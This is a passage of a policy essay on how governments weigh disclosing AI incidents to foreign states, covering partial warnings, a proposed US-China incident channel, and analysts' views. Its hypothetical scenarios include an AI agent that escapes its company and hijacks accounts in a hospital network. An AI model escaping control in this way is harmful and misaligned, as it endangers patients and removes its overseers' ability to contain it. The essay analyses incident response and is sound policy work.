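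After a capability surprise, there is nothing abroad to remove. With *p* at 0.1, *B* would have to exceed 8.6 for disclosure to be worthwhile, so the rule favours silence unless foreigners can do something valuable with the news. Sometimes they can, as when a model can find serious flaws in a foreign company's software. Only that company can repair the original product, and users everywhere depend on the repair.

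Once other developers' models have the same dangerous capability, a government has less to lose by admitting that one of its own models has it, and outsiders are more likely to guess that it does. But the warning is also less useful by then, because attackers may already have the capability too. A government that weighs only its own losses will therefore tend to disclose too late for the warning to help much.

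## How far a limited or private warning removes the reasons for silence

A government that finds a full admission too damaging can disclose only part of what happened, or tell only some states. It then avoids some of the damage, but the warning is less useful, and the information it withheld may still come out.

### Four kinds of partial warning

| Warning | Reasons for silence it weakens | Reasons it leaves in place | What recipients go without |
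|---|---|---|---|
| Technical signs without their origin | Fear of sabotage, prestige, harm to a national company | Fear that the recipient will trace the source | An explanation of intent, and anyone to ask for more |
| Private warning to one rival | Public embarrassment, pressure at home for a halt, lost customers | Revealing capabilities, fear of sabotage, protecting sources | Freedom to explain the danger openly at home; other states learn nothing |
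| Warning to allies only | Fear of sabotage, losing ground to a rival | Harm to a company in its main foreign markets, protecting sources | Help from the rival, which learns nothing even if the system is on its networks |
| Early bare notice, details later | Revealing capabilities, fear of an attack while the system is still running | Prestige, demands for inspection | At first, the means to find the system |

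A government might send a foreign cyber-defence centre a list of hijacked accounts and stolen passwords without saying that the intruder is an AI agent that escaped from one of its own companies. To hide the origin, it would also have to omit the addresses of that company's data centre. The defenders could lock the agent out, but they wouldn't learn that the intrusion was an accident, and they might ask how the sender knew which passwords the agent had. The warning could therefore make them more likely to suspect a deliberate attack.

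Leaving out the origin of a warning works better after a capability surprise. If a model has found serious flaws in a foreign company's software, the government can report the flaws without mentioning the model. Software makers routinely receive such reports from researchers, though a sudden flood of them might reveal that a model found the flaws.

A private warning to a rival keeps the incident out of the newspapers, but it informs the government best able to exploit the incident. The rival can also threaten to publish the warning. To protect its own hospitals and power companies, the rival has to give them some reason to act, and the warning becomes less private with each one it tells.

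Telling only allies largely avoids the danger of sabotage, but it does little to protect a company that sells mainly to those allies. Australia's anger at OpenAI shows that a friendly government can still make trouble for a company.

Carnegie and Carson point out that a warning without details is hard to act on or believe. Sending a bare notice early and the details later partly solves this problem. In the meantime, the government can shut down the copies it controls and have a flaw repaired, which makes the details safer to release. States chose a similar sequence for nuclear accidents after the Chernobyl disaster, which Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, credit with prompting new duties of openness. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted in September 1986, requires a country to report at once an accident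 with serious effects across its borders and to supply further information later. A government that sends a bare AI notice can't easily withhold the details afterwards, because the recipient may then assume the worst.

Whether a partial warning is better than silence depends heavily on whether the rest stays hidden. Take the earlier illustrative figures of 10 for the cost of admission, 4 for the penalty and an even chance of discovery, and suppose that a full warning would prevent harm worth 2. Silence then costs 0.5 × (10 + 4) = 7 on average, and full disclosure costs 10 − 2 = 8. Suppose a partial warning costs 3 immediately and prevents harm worth 1.5. If the rest comes out, which has a probability *q*, the government loses the other 7 and pays a smaller penalty of 2. Its average loss is

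3 − 1.5 + 9*q*.

If *q* is 0.5, the loss is 6, which is lower than under either alternative. But if the warning prompts investigators to look for the source and raises *q* to 0.8, the loss is 8.7, which is higher than under both. This is a particular problem for technical signs, since they are meant to make the recipient search its records.

### The US-China incident channel in the official texts

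The United States and China have agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", through which each could privately warn its rival. The agreement is part of the seventh item in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), in which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the results of Xi's state visit to Washington in September. Under the same item, the two countries agree to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November.

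The White House's wording, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same but uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither version of the sentence about the channel defines an incident or obliges a government to report one. The Chinese text also records a separate agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

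On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let the two governments alert each other directly to serious incidents. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), he meant incidents involving the notifying country's own models. That is narrower than what he and Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed in September, which also covered rogue AI elsewhere in the world, and it would mean that governments used the channel mainly to report on themselves.

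Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua, they agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, and Xi called for closer communication on AI's security risks. Global Times's (2026) account of the meeting doesn't mention the incident channel. The United States had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared.

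Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content or timing. In Shenzhen he had spoken of safeguards "at least on a minimal basis", but when a journalist asked what that meant, he said he and Xi hadn't discussed definitions, according to Czech site iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Bessent later told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement.

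As of late November, neither government appears to have published operating rules for the channel. EconoTimes found no public information about who would staff it, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert. There is also no published deadline for sending a warning, or rule on what the recipient may do with sensitive information. The governments may have settled some of this privately. If they haven't, the channel could fail for bureaucratic reasons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response.

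### What American and Chinese analysts expect

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. They could then agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. The United States had state reporting laws and a voluntary accord with its leading companies, so Washington might have nothing to send because no company had reported an incident to it.

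Kyle Chan of Brookings says the channel might handle an incident such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. He thinks cooperation might begin with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though distrust could hinder even that, according to EconoTimes. His colleague Melanie Sisson would also include deliberate attacks that use AI. She says that if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, both countries' leaders should hear of it quickly.

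Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows, although talks could still help each government understand the risks. Trump's comments after the summit support this view. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A president who thinks this way might approve sharing a list of stolen passwords but is unlikely to approve sharing a description of what a secret model can do.

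Chinese analysts also favour a narrow scope. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, collects several of their views. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and recommends narrower measures, such as communication about AI incidents and joint or parallel exercises. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants reciprocal exchanges on incident reporting, but says China wouldn't accept being "folded passively" into rules the United States wrote alone. In September, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told The Straits Times that named contacts, a shared classification of incidents and emergency procedures would help both sides clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis.

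Cai's demand for reciprocity may be hard to meet. Most of the serious incidents that became public in 2026 involved American companies, so even if both governments reported honestly, most of the early reports might come from the United States. American officials could then suspect China of hiding its own incidents. But China might have had fewer incidents, or its companies might not have told the government about them.

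Some Chinese scholars doubt that the talks will change the competition. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told NDTV that the Shenzhen summit wouldn't alter Washington's choice to compete strategically with China. Cui Fan of the University of International Business and Economics said in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (Global Times, 2026) that the United States appears to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. An incident channel could work under those conditions, but only for incidents both governments can discuss without giving up that advantage.

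### An escaped agent in a hospital network

Suppose an AI agent from an American company enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu. The company tells Washington, which sends Beijing the name of the hospital, the accounts the agent has taken over and the time it entered. A Chinese official calls the hospital, and its staff disconnect the affected machines, save their records and report what else they find.

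The channel suits this case because both governments want the agent out, and they can start removing it by sharing a few technical facts, without discussing how capable the model is. Staff may soon notice failing equipment, so silence is unlikely to protect the secret for long, and it could lead to deaths. Beijing would also learn early from the warning that nobody had ordered an attack on the hospital.

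*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a design that fits such a case closely, though its recommendations are provisional. The channel would be voluntary and limited to technical facts, with no discussion of blame and no exchange of intelligence. In one possible arrangement, the US State Department would run the American end with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that already tests models from the major American developers. The Chinese foreign ministry would run the other end, with technical help from the Cyberspace Administration of China.

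The weakest part of the arrangement may be the company's report to its own government. OpenAI took 29 days after recording the Medicare breach to notify Australia, and a similar delay in telling Washington would make even an excellent channel useless to the hospital. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told The Straits Times that the lack of private-sector involvement is a key gap in the plan. Elmgren and Koh agree that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they don't think the governments should wait for it to mature before building the channel.

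Once the agent is gone, Beijing will want to know how it escaped and whether it could happen again. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose regular talks that would include a joint review after each incident. They model these on the two militaries' long-running talks about encounters at sea. A review could show Beijing that the company had fixed the fault, but it would also renew the demands for a full account that the first short notice had avoided.

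### Stolen weights when the recipient is the suspected thief

If Washington discovered a theft of model weights and suspected Chinese intelligence, using the channel would alert the suspected thief. Washington would also have little to ask for. Beijing wouldn't need help protecting itself from a model its own spies had taken, and it would probably deny the theft.

Elmgren and Koh would handle clearly hostile incidents attributed to a state through other mechanisms, but keep theft by third parties within the channel's scope. Washington may not know at first whether a state or criminals committed a theft. If it assumes criminals were responsible and alerts Beijing, it may be warning the thief. If it always reports thefts by criminals and never those it blames on Beijing, Chinese officials who learn of an unreported theft could infer that Washington suspects them.

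The channel is much more useful if criminals really are responsible, because neither government wants them to have a powerful model. In May, Bessent described the planned talks as an effort to stop such models from spreading to non-state actors. Scholars at Tsinghua University's security research centre, CISS, say misuse by non-state actors is perhaps the most promising area for cooperation.

If Beijing is the likely thief, a warning to allies protects more people at less risk to the source. Washington can tell them which attacks to expect without explaining how it learned of the theft. It can also accuse Beijing publicly once it has evidence it can safely reveal.

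### An unexpected military capability in an unreleased model

Suppose American researchers find that an unreleased model can locate submarines from ordinary ocean data. No system has escaped, and nobody outside the laboratory has suffered harm. This wouldn't count as an incident under Elmgren and Koh's definition, which requires a danger to life or property that calls for an urgent, large-scale response.

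China would still badly want to know, because it relies partly on submarines to deter a nuclear attack. But a useful warning would have to reveal the capability, and China could respond by changing how it hides its submarines or by trying to build a similar model. If China were told only that a model had done something unexpected, it would be alarmed but would not know what to protect.

The civilian agencies that Elmgren and Koh propose as hosts would probably have no authority to release a military secret. The planned military memorandum concerns communication in a crisis, and neither government is likely to treat its own new advantage as a crisis. The understanding on human control that Bessent described is about who makes military decisions, not what a model can do.

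Even if Washington told Beijing, China would have trouble checking the claim. Wilkinson and colleagues think China can't accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights, and the United States would be very unlikely to offer such access to a military model. Exchanging methods for testing models, which Bessent expects, might help a little. But China could use a shared test to find the same capability in its own models, so Washington has a reason to leave the most revealing tests out of the exchange.

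### When the recipient exploits or ignores a warning

A recipient can use a warning to gain an advantage unrelated to the incident. Elmgren and Koh report a concern on the American side that China might demand concessions for taking part in the channel, as it has with earlier arrangements. They think the best protection is for both countries to be about equally worried about AI incidents, so that neither sees the channel as a favour to the other. Shared worry gives both a reason to keep the channel open, but it doesn't stop a recipient from exploiting a particular flaw or publishing an embarrassing detail.

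The recipient may also fail to answer. China left American calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline unanswered after US aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. Calls on another line, between the two defence ministries, need 48 hours' notice, according to Elmgren and Koh. An article in China-US Focus, written after AI talks in 2024, called an incident hotline "of questionable value" because of problems with such lines.

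In 1999 and 2001, Washington was calling about harm that had already happened, and Beijing may have refused to answer partly to show its anger. A warning about an AI agent in a hospital gives the recipient a better reason to answer, because it contains information the recipient needs immediately. But the warning could still fail if it came during a crisis over Taiwan, or if it went to the wrong office, as Norway's rocket notice did in 1995.

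Elmgren and Koh suggest regular exchanges outside emergencies so that staff on both sides stay in practice. They also prefer civilian hosts because governments may be especially likely to cut military contacts in a dispute. Contacts between leaders survived one recent trade dispute. The United States restricted remote access to some advanced chips on 16 November, and Trump and Xi still met three days later, despite China's objections to the restriction. A military confrontation would test those contacts more severely.

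### When a rival discovers an allies-only warning

A warning becomes harder to keep private as more governments receive it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each ally has a 10% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one leaks it is then about 34% with four allies (1 − 0.9⁴) and 65% with ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A government that tells many allies should plan for its rival to find out.

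A rival might notice the effects of a private warning even if nobody leaked it. If Washington warned its allies about an escaped agent, their power companies, hospitals and military commands might all change passwords and cut network connections on the same night. Chinese intelligence could mistake this for preparation for a cyberattack on China. Beijing might put its forces on alert, and it would be even more suspicious if it then found the agent in a Chinese network.

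If an agent escaped, Washington could reduce this danger by sending Beijing a bare notice while giving its allies the details. The notice would explain the sudden activity but reveal little about the model. This wouldn't work if a model were stolen and Beijing were the suspected thief. Washington would then have to tell fewer allies, leaving the others exposed, or accept a greater chance that Beijing would find out.
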